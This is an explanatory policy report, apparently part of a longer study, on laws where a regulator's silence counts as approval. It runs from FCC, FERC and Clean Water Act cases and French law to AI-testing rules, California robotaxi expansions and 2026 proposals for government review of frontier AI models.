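The user-fee targets are also looser than a silence-means-consent rule. The FDA can miss one deadline in ten and still meet its goal, so it can take extra time over the drugs that worry it most. If silence meant approval, those drugs would be the most likely to go on sale before the FDA had finished reviewing them.

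## What happens in law when a regulator is silent, overloaded or deadlocked?

US courts review an agency's decision mainly by examining its reasons, and they can send the decision back if the reasons are bad, even if they agree with the result. When the FDA approves a drug in a hurry, someone at the agency still makes the decision and records the reasons. If an application is approved because the agency didn't respond by the deadline, there are no reasons to examine, and there may be no order to challenge. This mostly hurts people other than the applicant, such as its competitors, customers and neighbors.

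### A grant that no majority supported

The dispute in the D.C. Circuit's *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007) began when Verizon asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, to stop applying several rules to its broadband services. The FCC has a year to decide such a petition and can extend that by 90 days (D.C. Circuit, 2006). If the FCC doesn't deny the petition in time, it legally counts as granted.

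One of the FCC's five seats was empty, and the other four members split two to two on a draft that would have granted part of Verizon's petition and refused the rest. When the deadline passed, the FCC announced in a press release that the petition had been granted by operation of law. Verizon got everything it had asked for, although even the two members who voted for the draft had supported granting only part of it.

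Competing carriers and New Jersey's advocate for ratepayers sued, arguing that a tied vote normally leaves things as they are, so the petition had failed. The judges disagreed, finding that the FCC had not acted and that Congress had granted the petition by deciding in advance what would follow from inaction. That left the court no agency action to review, and no agency reasoning either, since the two supporters' joint statement gave only their own views.

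The challengers warned that the FCC could now avoid judicial review of any petition it wanted to grant, just by not acting. The court replied that this followed from the system Congress had chosen, and it saw no sign of bad faith. It also conceded that it would lose jurisdiction "in what may be the hardest cases", those that split the commissioners evenly. The challengers had a point, because an agency that wants to grant a petition but can't justify doing so has a reason to let the deadline pass.

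### Electricity prices and the 2018 repair

In February 2014 ISO New England, the nonprofit that runs the region's electricity markets, held an auction for capacity, meaning promises to have power available three years later. There was too little competition, so administrative rules set the price, and the region's annual capacity costs rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3 billion. Connecticut and the consumer group Public Citizen objected. A settlement that FERC had approved in 2006 entitled them to have their objections judged by the usual standard of whether a rate is "just and reasonable".

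Two of FERC's four members at the time saw evidence that someone had used market power and wanted to examine the prices. The other two would have approved them. One of those two, FERC's chair, thought the agency had no authority to look into the prices as long as the auction had followed approved rules. The 60 days ran out, the prices took effect, and FERC's secretary told the objectors that there was no order to reconsider.

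In *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2016), Public Citizen argued that the commission's tie had effectively rejected its challenge for a reason that was contrary to law. The D.C. Circuit judges called that reason "questionable at best" but dismissed the case because they had no power to assess it. They left any remedy to Congress.

The objectors could still file a complaint, but they would have had to prove the prices were unreasonable. Before a rate takes effect, as in the Louisiana case, the utility has to justify it. The tie therefore let the prices take effect and moved the burden of proof onto the customers.

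The judges contrasted this with two other laws. One gives the Interior Secretary 45 days to act on a gambling agreement between a state and a Native American tribe. If the Secretary does nothing, the agreement counts as approved, "but only to the extent" that it complies with the law. The same court had earlier read those words as requiring the Secretary to reject unlawful agreements, a duty judges can enforce. The other law lets people sue when the Federal Election Commission fails to act on their complaint. If the commission's vote is tied, courts treat the statements of the members who voted to dismiss the complaint as the commission's reasons.

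Congress took a similar approach to electricity in 2018. If FERC misses the 60-day deadline because its members are tied two against two, or because too few are in office to vote, the law now treats its failure to act as an order accepting the rate. Objectors can ask for rehearing and then go to court. Each commissioner must put their views in writing.

Congress addressed the kind of deadlock that had embarrassed FERC, but as worded, its repair does not cover a rate that takes effect because FERC was too busy to deal with the filing. This gap is odd, because in a tie at least four people have considered the filing, while an overloaded agency may not have read it at all.

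### Two ties in two weeks

The 2021 tie over PJM's capacity market was the first case under the new provision. PJM had a rule that raised certain low bids in its auction to a minimum price. In 2019 FERC made PJM extend the rule to nearly all power plants that received state subsidies, and in July 2021 PJM proposed to narrow it again. After the tie let the change take effect, power generators sued. They argued that a divided commission cannot have shared reasons, so a court must always find its inaction arbitrary.

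The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected this because it would have let any objector cancel a silent approval by suing. The court instead reviewed the 86-page joint statement of the two commissioners who had supported the change, gave it the same deference as a majority decision, and upheld the result. The other two commissioners had called the change anticompetitive, but the court found that the joint statement adequately addressed their objections. The default rule broke the tie, and the court then deferred to the side that rule had favored. If the law had treated a tie as a refusal, the same deference might have protected the opposite outcome.

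The second tie came less than two weeks later, over a proposed platform on which utilities in the Southeast could trade electricity every fifteen minutes (*Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, D.C. Circuit, 2023). Commissioners Christie and Danly had opposed PJM's change but voted for the platform, while their two colleagues did the reverse. Both proposals took effect, so the tie favored the applicant regardless of which commissioners were opposed.

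This case also shows how hard it can be to tell when a silent approval happened. The utilities first filed in February 2021. FERC twice found the filing deficient, and each time the utilities' answer restarted the 60 days. On October 13 FERC announced that the platform's rules had taken effect the day before. Objectors asked for rehearing on November 12, thirty days after the announcement. FERC rejected their requests as late because, by its count, its time to decide had expired on October 11. It acknowledged that it had never explained in an order how to calculate the deadline in such a case. In July 2023 the court granted part of the objectors' challenge to this and related orders and sent the case back to FERC.

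### Water permits and agreed delay

Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a company that needs a federal license for a dam must first ask the state to certify that the project will meet water-quality standards. The state can refuse, which blocks the license, or attach conditions. If it doesn't act within a reasonable time, which can't exceed one year, the law treats the requirement as waived and the state loses both powers. This is a milder form of silent approval, since the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission still has to decide on the license.

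A year is often too short, for instance when the state wants a study of how fish get past the dam. For decades, states and applicants handled this by having the applicant withdraw its request and resubmit it, much as merging companies do.

The D.C. Circuit's *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019) describes an extreme case of this practice on the Klamath River in California and Oregon. PacifiCorp's license for a series of dams there expired in 2006, and it kept running them on annual interim licenses, though they didn't meet modern environmental standards. In 2010 PacifiCorp, the two states and others signed a settlement that aimed to take dams out of service by 2020. Under it, the states put their water reviews on hold, and PacifiCorp agreed to withdraw and refile its requests whenever the one-year deadline was near. It did this with a one-page letter that withdrew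 and resubmitted the same request.

The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation is downstream, had not signed. It asked FERC to declare that the states had waived their authority, and sued when FERC refused. The judges agreed with the tribe, holding that resubmitting an identical request under such an agreement did not start a new one-year review period. They called the states' conduct "deliberate and contractual idleness". At the time of briefing, 27 of the 43 license applications before FERC were waiting for a state certification, four of them for more than ten years. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December, according to Troutman's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Clean Water Act Section 401 Case*.

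A deadline usually protects the applicant from a slow regulator. On the Klamath, the applicant and the regulators were both content to wait, and the deadline protected a tribe living below the dams. The tribe wanted the states to lose their water review because the delay kept old dams running. It had no part in the others' agreement to delay. Merger law gives outsiders no similar protection when the companies and the agency agree on more time.

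Later rulings have kept the 2019 decision narrow. The village of Morrisville, Vermont, twice withdrew and resubmitted its request for a hydroelectric project while it negotiated with the state. It challenged the resulting conditions in state court and lost, then argued that Vermont had waived its authority by allowing the withdrawals. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Village of Morrisville, Vermont v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025) because the village had withdrawn its requests to gain time for itself. The D.C. Circuit (2025) ruled similarly against a Nevada Irrigation District petition over two California projects. The law firm Troutman writes that no court since 2019 has found enough evidence of a coordinated scheme to withdraw and resubmit. But in 2021 another appeals court upheld a waiver where New York had asked an applicant to agree to a later date of receipt.

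The distinction depends on who wanted the delay, which is hard to establish when both sides did. Morrisville cited internal emails about a suggestion from state officials, but the judges found that Morrisville had acted in its own interest.

On December 2, 2026, the EPA (2026) announced a rule that forbids states and tribes from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests. The rule also sets a single list of information that is enough to start a review. Sidley's *EPA Proposes Changes to Provide More Certainty for Clean Water Act* says states had differed over what starts the one-year review period. The EPA argues that some states had used the process to block or delay projects for reasons unrelated to water quality. Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal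 Register.

When the EPA proposed the rule, the California State Water Resources Control Board (2026) objected that it would undermine the state's role in protecting its water. The board said it would fall back on state law but might not always be able to.

A state that still lacks data near the end of the year can certify the project anyway, let the deadline pass and lose its right to decide, or refuse and invite the applicant to reapply. The applicant can presumably still withdraw, but the state can no longer suggest that it do so. The rule may therefore lead to more refusals, much as the old sixty-day limit on drug reviews led to letters about missing material.

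### Europe's general rule and its exceptions

In the US cases, Congress set each deadline for one kind of filing. Some European laws instead make silent approval the general rule, with listed exceptions.

The EU's Services Directive of 2006 applies to businesses such as hotels, builders and estate agents. Under Article 13, an authority must set a time limit for deciding on a permit and announce it in advance. The period starts once the applicant has submitted all the documents, and the authority can extend it once if the case is complex. If the authority doesn't answer in time, the permit is treated as granted (Article 13(4)). A country may choose a different default if an overriding public interest justifies it, including "a legitimate interest of third parties". It can, for example, treat silence as a refusal that the applicant can challenge in court. The directive does not cover some sectors,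 including healthcare, banking, gambling and private security.

France went further in 2013. For more than a century, silence from a French authority had generally meant refusal. A law of November 12 that year reversed this, so that two months of silence now generally means acceptance. The same law excluded several kinds of request:

- requests for something other than a decision about an individual case
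- complaints, appeals, and requests outside any procedure set by law or regulation
- most requests for money
- requests from public employees to their own administration
- cases in which silent acceptance would conflict with France's international or EU obligations, national security, civil liberties, constitutional principles or public order

The government can also exempt a procedure by decree because of the decision's subject or for "good administration", a phrase broad enough to justify almost any exemption. It issued dozens of these decrees in autumn 2014, shortly before the rule took effect for national authorities.

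Silence can't grant money, presumably because a slow office would then be spending public funds without deciding to. The exception for liberties has a clearer history. In 1995 France's Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have approved applications to install surveillance cameras if the authority didn't answer. The people on camera were not party to the application, and the Council held that the protection of their freedom couldn't depend on how diligent an official was.

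The European Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to pollution in *Commission v Belgium* (case C-230/00), decided in 2001. Belgian regional rules allowed tacit permits for activities covered by five EU directives on waste, air pollution, discharges into water, groundwater and environmental impact assessment. Four of the directives required a permit before the activity began, and the fifth required an environmental assessment before a permit was granted. The court held that authorities therefore had to examine every application individually, which a tacit permit doesn't ensure. It did not need to find that a tacit permit had caused pollution.

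This objection differs from the American one. The US judges asked whether there was a decision they could review, and Congress could solve that problem by declaring that silence counts as an order. Such a declaration would not resolve the Belgian objection, because nobody would have examined the application. The same problem would arise if a law required someone to evaluate a frontier model before its release but allowed the release if the evaluation never took place.

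The decisions exempt from these rules mostly concern harm to third parties, public money, or duties that require the authority to act. Many of the decisions with the most at stake raise these issues, though applications from a hotel or a hairdresser seldom do. This helps explain why a general rule of silent approval has so many exceptions.

French law also treats a silent acceptance as the authority's own decision, so a neighbor or a competitor has something to challenge and can ask a court to annul it. The authority can withdraw an unlawful acceptance within four months. Where an explicit permit would have to be made public, the authority must publish the application and the date on which silence will become acceptance. People who might object then learn about the application in time to get the authority to look at it, and they know when the period for challenging an acceptance would begin.

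## Where do AI rules already let silence count as permission?

The European Court of Justice objected to Belgium's tacit pollution permits because EU directives required someone to examine each application. The EU's own AI law nevertheless has a silence-means-consent rule for tests of AI systems on the public. California sets a deadline for reviewing robotaxi expansions, but companies must still wait for approval. A bill in the US Congress would count an agency's silence in favor of AI companies that want exemptions from federal rules.

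### Thirty days to object to a test on the public

Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a company can test a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, on real people before selling it. It can do this in a regulatory sandbox, a testing scheme that an authority supervises, or run the test itself under Article 60. A test that meets the article's conditions doesn't count as putting the system on the market or into service.

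The company must send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where it will run the test. The plan covers the test's aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the test and the plan count as approved.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act has no procedure for pausing the deadline, and it is unclear whether a letter asking for missing information counts as an answer. An authority that sent one on day 29 would presumably argue that it does. Under *Article 76*, an objection must give its grounds and explain how the company can challenge it. Letting the deadline pass requires no explanation, so an overworked official is in a similar position to the patent examiner who finds it easier to grant than to refuse.

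The exception for countries whose law doesn't provide for tacit approval leaves unclear whether a general rule like France's is enough or whether a country needs one specifically for AI tests. A company that can choose where to run its test has a reason to pick a country where silence counts as approval.

As with drug trials, much of the protection comes from conditions that apply whether or not anyone has read the plan:

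- The company registers the test in an EU database.
- Participants give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without a reason and have their data deleted.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse or disregard what the system recommends or decides.
- The company reports serious incidents. It must then fix the problem at once, or suspend or end the test.
- The company is liable for any damage under the ordinary liability laws.

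These conditions are weakest for police systems. If asking for consent would make a police test impossible, the company can skip it, as long as the test doesn't harm the subjects and their data is deleted afterward. Police tests also go into a section of the database that the public can't see. In a country with tacit approval, such a test could begin without an answer from the authority, the consent of its subjects, or a public record. The French ruling on surveillance cameras rested on a similar concern.

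A test can last six months. The company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. It doesn't need an answer, so extending a test takes less permission than starting one. The authority can still make unannounced inspections, order changes to the test, suspend it or end it.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). It kept the 30-day rule and extended it to more systems. Article 60 used to cover only a list of sensitive uses, such as policing and border control. It now also covers AI in products regulated by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices, although any testing rules in those laws still apply. The European Union's stated reason, in the recitals, is to foster innovation,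 "subject to sufficient safeguards".

The EU AI Act has a separate rule, without tacit approval, for testing AI in another group of products that includes cars and aircraft. Under the new *Article 60a*, a country may allow these tests if it adopts a framework for them, and the company and the authority must agree on the testing plan. The article keeps most of Article 60's safeguards but omits the 30-day clause. It also omits the requirement that the system's decisions be reversible, perhaps because actions such as braking a car can't be undone.

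The new testing provisions have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. But the Omnibus postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review. Until then, a company can often sell such a system without meeting those duties, so it has less reason to test it under Article 60. It may be some time before anyone can count how often the thirty days pass without an answer.

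### California's advice letters

Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars can operate safely and where. A company can't expand its territory without the DMV's approval. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates paid passenger service and requires a safety plan that covers matters such as how a rider can reach a human for help and what the company does if someone outside threatens the passengers.

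To change its service, a company sends the CPUC an advice letter. The CPUC's *General Order 96-B* sets out this procedure as a quick review for requests expected "neither to be controversial nor to raise important policy questions". The commissioners vote on a company's first request to run a paid driverless service. Once they approve it, CPUC staff decide on later changes that would materially affect the safety plan, including expansions to new cities.

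Anyone can protest within 20 days of the filing, and the company then has five business days to reply. The staff have 30 days for an initial review and can suspend the letter for up to 120 more days. They can take longer if the company agrees in writing or the commissioners need to decide the matter.

For utilities, the main users of advice letters, silence can count as permission. The California Court of Appeal held in *Southern Cal. Edison Co. v. Public Utilities Com* (2000) that an electric company's new account had taken effect 40 days after filing because the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) hadn't suspended it. The current period is 30 days. Under the CPUC's *Third Interim Opinion Adopting Certain Requirements Regarding Advice Letter Filing*, its staff can suspend letters that would otherwise take effect automatically. The staff can do this by sending a notice, without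 finding anything wrong with the request.

A protest also prevents automatic approval. If anyone objects in time, even without good grounds, the letter can take effect only with written approval. Outsiders lack this power under the American merger and drug-trial deadlines, where a competitor or a patient can complain but can't change the default.

A robotaxi company doesn't seem to get silent approval even if nobody protests. The General Order limits such approval to certain utility filings, mostly about prices, and to rate increases that the CPUC has already approved. Any other letter is suspended automatically if the staff haven't decided by day 30. The CPUC's *Advice Letter Tiers*, an earlier explanation of the system, describes automatic approval more broadly, so a company might argue that an unprotested expansion could take effect automatically. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, didn't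 try this in 2024. Its *Advice Letter 0002* (2024) asked for permission to take effect once the staff approved it.

California's clock for robotaxis is therefore only a target deadline.

### Waymo's move to Los Angeles

On January 11, 2024, the DMV approved Waymo's driverless service in parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula. Waymo sent its advice letter to the CPUC eight days later. By the February 8 deadline, staff had received five protests and 81 letters of support, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024). The supporters included chambers of commerce, disability groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

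Four of the protests came from local governments and their agencies:

- South San Francisco took no position on the expansion itself but objected that the procedure gave the public too little notice and too little chance to submit evidence.
- San Mateo County complained that Waymo hadn't talked to its leaders, then corrected itself, since Waymo had met with several of them.
- The Los Angeles Department of Transportation wanted more data and more local oversight. It also asked the CPUC to wait for a state bill that would give cities more control.
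- The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wanted the commissioners to vote on the request and to approve expansion only in increments.

The fifth protest, from a taxi drivers' group, argued that the safety plan didn't deal adequately with firefighters and other first responders.

The staff then suspended the letter until June 19. Insurance Journal reported that the application was on hold amid growing safety concerns, while Waymo described suspension as part of the CPUC's standard process. Waymo's description was closer to the truth, since the suspension gave the staff a few more days and was not a finding of danger. The staff approved the expansion on March 1, only 42 days after the filing, and Waymo could start charging passengers that day.

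The staff rejected all five protests as improper. Under the General Order, nobody can use a protest to reopen a policy the CPUC has already settled, and a 2020 decision had settled how robotaxi companies could expand. The staff could consider only whether Waymo's revised safety plan met that decision's requirements. They left the safety of the cars to the DMV and told critics to raise policy questions in the CPUC's separate rulemaking.

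The taxi drivers and three of the local bodies appealed to the commissioners in March. Los Angeles argued that a quick staff review was unsuitable because the expansion would substantially change transportation in the city. CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* (2024) found no legal error, because the 2020 decision had expressly assigned the review of such expansions to the staff. The commissioners upheld the approval on June 20. By then, Waymo had been free to carry paying passengers for almost four months, because an approval stays in force during an appeal.

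The staff probably applied the rules correctly, but those rules gave local governments little say when the expansion affected them. To influence it, Los Angeles would have had to object in 2020, years before Waymo asked to charge passengers there. A request that agencies in both Los Angeles and San Francisco opposed hardly seems uncontroversial. Those agencies could take part in the rulemaking, but it couldn't stop this expansion in the meantime.

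### Two more expansions

| Expansion | Filed | Protests | Letters of support | Approved | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles and the Peninsula | January 19, 2024 | 5 | 81 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | March 26, 2025 | 0 | 23 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | January 28, 2026 | 2 | 29 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

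The San José request had no protests, according to CPUC (2025), but it took effect only when the staff approved it in writing, well after day 30. It also took longer than the Los Angeles request, which had five protests. There are only three cases, and they give no sign that protests determine how long the staff take.

The 2026 expansion shows most clearly that silence isn't permission. According to CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, staff suspended Waymo's letter through June 27, the end of the 150 days the rules allow for an ordinary staff review. That date passed without a decision, and Waymo waited another 48 days. Waymo may have agreed in writing to the longer wait, but CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) doesn't mention an agreement. Under a silence-means-consent rule with the same time limit, Waymo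 could have started on June 28.

In May the staff had asked Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had protested in February that stalled robotaxis could block buses and trolleys, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. The staff rejected this protest as improper too. They may have thought of the question about disruptions themselves, but the protest suggests that an objection with no legal force can show a reviewer what to ask. If silence had counted as approval after 30 days, with no suspension, the service could have started two months before the staff asked.

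Waymo could keep running its existing services throughout, since a suspension doesn't affect permissions a company already has. Waiting therefore harms a company less when it is expanding a product than when it is launching its first. An AI developer that wants to give an existing model more abilities is usually in the same position, because it can keep selling the current version.

The rules are also changing. According to the CPUC's letters, the DMV had to be satisfied in 2024 that driverless cars were safe to operate, but by 2026 the test was whether they posed an unreasonable risk. The CPUC is conducting a new rulemaking on autonomous vehicles, and in the 2026 letter its staff referred San Diego's complaints about local control and competition with taxis to that rulemaking.

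### The SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies request temporary waivers of federal rules. He argues in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* that some rules could impede AI developers, and that records of waived rules would help Congress improve them. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026, when a database of AI laws copied its text (AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025)).

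A company would apply to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who would have 14 days to pass the application to each agency whose rules it concerns. Each agency would then have 90 days to approve or deny it, and could request one 30-day extension. If an agency sends no decision in time, the director "shall presume" that the agency doesn't object, and the director may proceed.

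A waiver would take effect only once the company had signed an agreement with the director and the head of the agency, so Public Citizen goes somewhat too far when it describes waivers as being granted automatically. The bill doesn't specify what would happen if the head of a silent agency refused to sign. The agency might be able to block the waiver, or the director might argue that the agency had lost its chance to object.

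An agency that wants to refuse must describe the risks, estimate how likely they are, and explain why it can't approve part of the request or fix the problem. The company can then appeal to the director, who can overrule the agency. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*, companies with waivers could still face civil or criminal liability for harm and would have to report incidents, which the bill requires within 72 hours.

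A waiver lasts two years, and a company can renew it four times, so a waiver that began with an agency's silence could last ten years. The director must grant each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken the agreement and can't fix the breach.

Silence would also be difficult to challenge in court. The bill lists the actions that judges can review, including an agency's recorded decision, a renewal and a revocation, but the list omits a presumption based on silence. People harmed by a waiver could therefore face the same problem as Verizon's competitors.

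Under the bill, the director can also apply for a waiver without waiting for a company to ask, if the waiver would advance AI in the United States. Companies can then apply to use it. If the agency responsible for the rule doesn't answer in time, the director may presume that the agency has no objection to the request. If the agency refuses, the director decides the appeal.

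## What review windows have been used or proposed for frontier AI models?

The SANDBOX Act would set a deadline for agencies that want to keep a rule in force, but it wouldn't require anyone to review a frontier model before its release. In 2026 the US government began asking for such reviews, and companies and legislators proposed ways to put them into law. Most of these plans let a developer release a model if the reviewer doesn't answer. But that summer, OpenAI held a model back until the Trump administration told it to go ahead.

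### The June order

In May the White House had a draft order that gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days. President Trump signed the order on June 2 with a 30-day limit and few other changes. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22.

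*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A model that was exceptional only at biology would apparently fall outside the order.

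Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose the trusted partners who will get it early. The government can have this access for at most 30 days, and under the order the access comes before the developer's planned release to the other partners.

This period works differently from the thirty days in drug and merger law. The days count back from a date the developer picks, rather than forward from a filing. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does, and the order sets no interval between the two releases. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government five days would apparently still be taking part in the framework. A drug company, by contrast, has to wait the full thirty days unless the FDA clears its trial sooner.

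The order doesn't require the government to finish testing within the 30 days or to give the developer an answer. It has no rule about silence and doesn't need one, since the developer isn't asking for permission. Trump's stated policy was to avoid "overly burdensome regulation" while dealing with the security risks of more capable models, and the order expressly does not authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If a review ran to day 40, the developer could refuse to wait any longer, but it couldn't sue under the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court.

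### Three models held back in June

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power against models already in use. It directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department relied on export controls, the rules on giving foreigners access to sensitive technology, and cited a security concern that it did not disclose.

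*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) reproduces a letter from five Democratic senators recounting what followed. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. The security concern later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A group of trusted partners got Mythos 5 back on June 26, and the department lifted the controls on June 30, eighteen days after the episode began.

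The closest parallel in drug law is a clinical hold on a trial that has already begun. But the FDA can order a hold only on listed grounds and must give written reasons. The senators could find no comparable public standard for what happened to Anthropic.

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes the company's explanation that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

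For those twelve days, OpenAI was in effect under an affirmative approval rule, with no date on which it could stop waiting, although no law required it to wait. The delay came between release to partners and release to the public, a period the June order doesn't cover, and the order's framework didn't exist yet.

The think tank argues that the administration had created a licensing system that was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing makes this plausible, but the think tank cites no explicit threat to OpenAI. The company also had its own reasons to cooperate, since it had called for mandatory government evaluations earlier that month.

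Both delays were shorter than the 30 days in the order, and much shorter than the 90 in the draft. The senators objected mainly to how unpredictable the delays were. They warned that customers and allies might turn to Chinese models if access to American ones could end without notice, and pointed out that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the June 12 directive. The rise is evidence of investors' expectations, but it doesn't show whether customers switched.

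### The unpublished framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. The White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also cites only an official's statement that the framework was final.

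In a letter on August 4, the senators asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it decides that a model is too risky, which laws it relies on, and what recourse an affected company has, including "timelines for decision" and any appeal. On September 10, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

A coalition of groups from the left and the right also wanted the framework released. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large AI companies had read it, while the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A company that knows how long a review will last can plan a launch around it, which gives it an advantage over smaller competitors that have to guess.

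The framework's text was still secret on October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists some basic things outsiders didn't know, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters because US developers also work with Britain's AI Security Institute. (Conner also wrote the think tank's analysis of the GPT-5.6 delay.)

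Because the framework's text is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a developer is free to launch when a review runs late, as under the June order, or has to keep waiting, as OpenAI did. They also can't tell whether a model released since August got thirty days of review, five days or none, unless the developer or the government discloses it.

### OpenAI's proposal for a missed deadline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the order, proposes that Congress require a CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models, once CAISI has the expertise and capacity. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it couldn't block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

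Congress would also set a deadline for CAISI. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could deploy the model "without penalty". This is the most explicit silence-means-consent rule in any of the main proposals for frontier models.

OpenAI doesn't specify how long the period would be, what would start it, or whether it would pause while CAISI waited for the developer to provide working access to the model. In merger reviews, the rules for starting and pausing the clock often matter more than the number of days. The phrase "other constraints" might even cover a delay caused by the developer.

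CAISI would have no veto, so a developer could release its model whether the evaluation was damning or unfinished. But an unfinished evaluation would leave no findings to publish, so a developer that expected a bad report would be better off if CAISI ran out of time, unless CAISI kept working and published its findings after the launch. OpenAI doesn't address that possibility.

OpenAI wants the rule mainly to protect what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and learning from each stage. A slow evaluator would discourage this. The company also argues against relying on a "single institutional gatekeeper" and wants developers to remain free to let outside researchers test a model before or during CAISI's review.

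It also recommends that Congress first build up CAISI with permanent legal status, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. CAISI might rarely miss a deadline with that support, but if Congress enacted the deadline without the money, CAISI would be in much the same position as the EPA was under the pre-2016 chemicals law.

OpenAI also recommends that federal agencies ban frontier systems from government devices unless the systems have gone through a recognized safety evaluation. This would limit the effect of a missed deadline. A model released because CAISI was late might be available to the public but still banned from government devices, unless an outside evaluation counted instead.

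### Three weeks for the NSA

Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in July. The bill would require a company to give an NSA center access to a frontier model, including its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), at least 21 days before putting the model on the market.

The bill requires the company to provide access, but it doesn't require the NSA to test each model within the 21 days or to reach a conclusion about it. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) overstated this requirement when it reported that the bill would make government testing mandatory. The bill has no approval step and no provision for a review that isn't finished in time, so when the 21 days are up, the company can release the model whether the NSA has approved of it, objected to it or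 never looked at it. Two weeks after introducing the bill, Warner signed the letter asking the administration for its decision timelines.

The three weeks could still be useful without a verdict. Warner's bill would let companies that run critical infrastructure, and their software suppliers, test an unreleased model in a secure facility to see how it affects their systems. If the model could break into a utility's network, the utility would have some time to fix the weakness before criminals got the same tool. The June order's early access for trusted partners has a similar purpose.

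The bill's penalty clause is harder to interpret. A company that breaks the access rule would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model is available without the NSA's security guidance. A company that gave access on time shouldn't owe anything, even if the guidance never arrives. But if a company was late, the fine could apparently keep growing until the NSA issued its guidance, and the bill sets no deadline for that. The company could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within seven days of a warning.

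PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill as S. 5061 and gives its status as introduced.

### Anthropic's plans for blocking a model

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework with no waiting period or review deadline. Developers would test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and would publish the results when they release a model. They would also regularly hire an independent evaluator for a separate assessment. The rules would apply to companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

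Anthropic argues that there should ultimately be a way to block dangerous models, but it offers a set of options instead of a single design. In one of them, a government agency could act if it found any of four violations:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator didn't have enough time or access to do the work properly.
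- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the model's safeguards.

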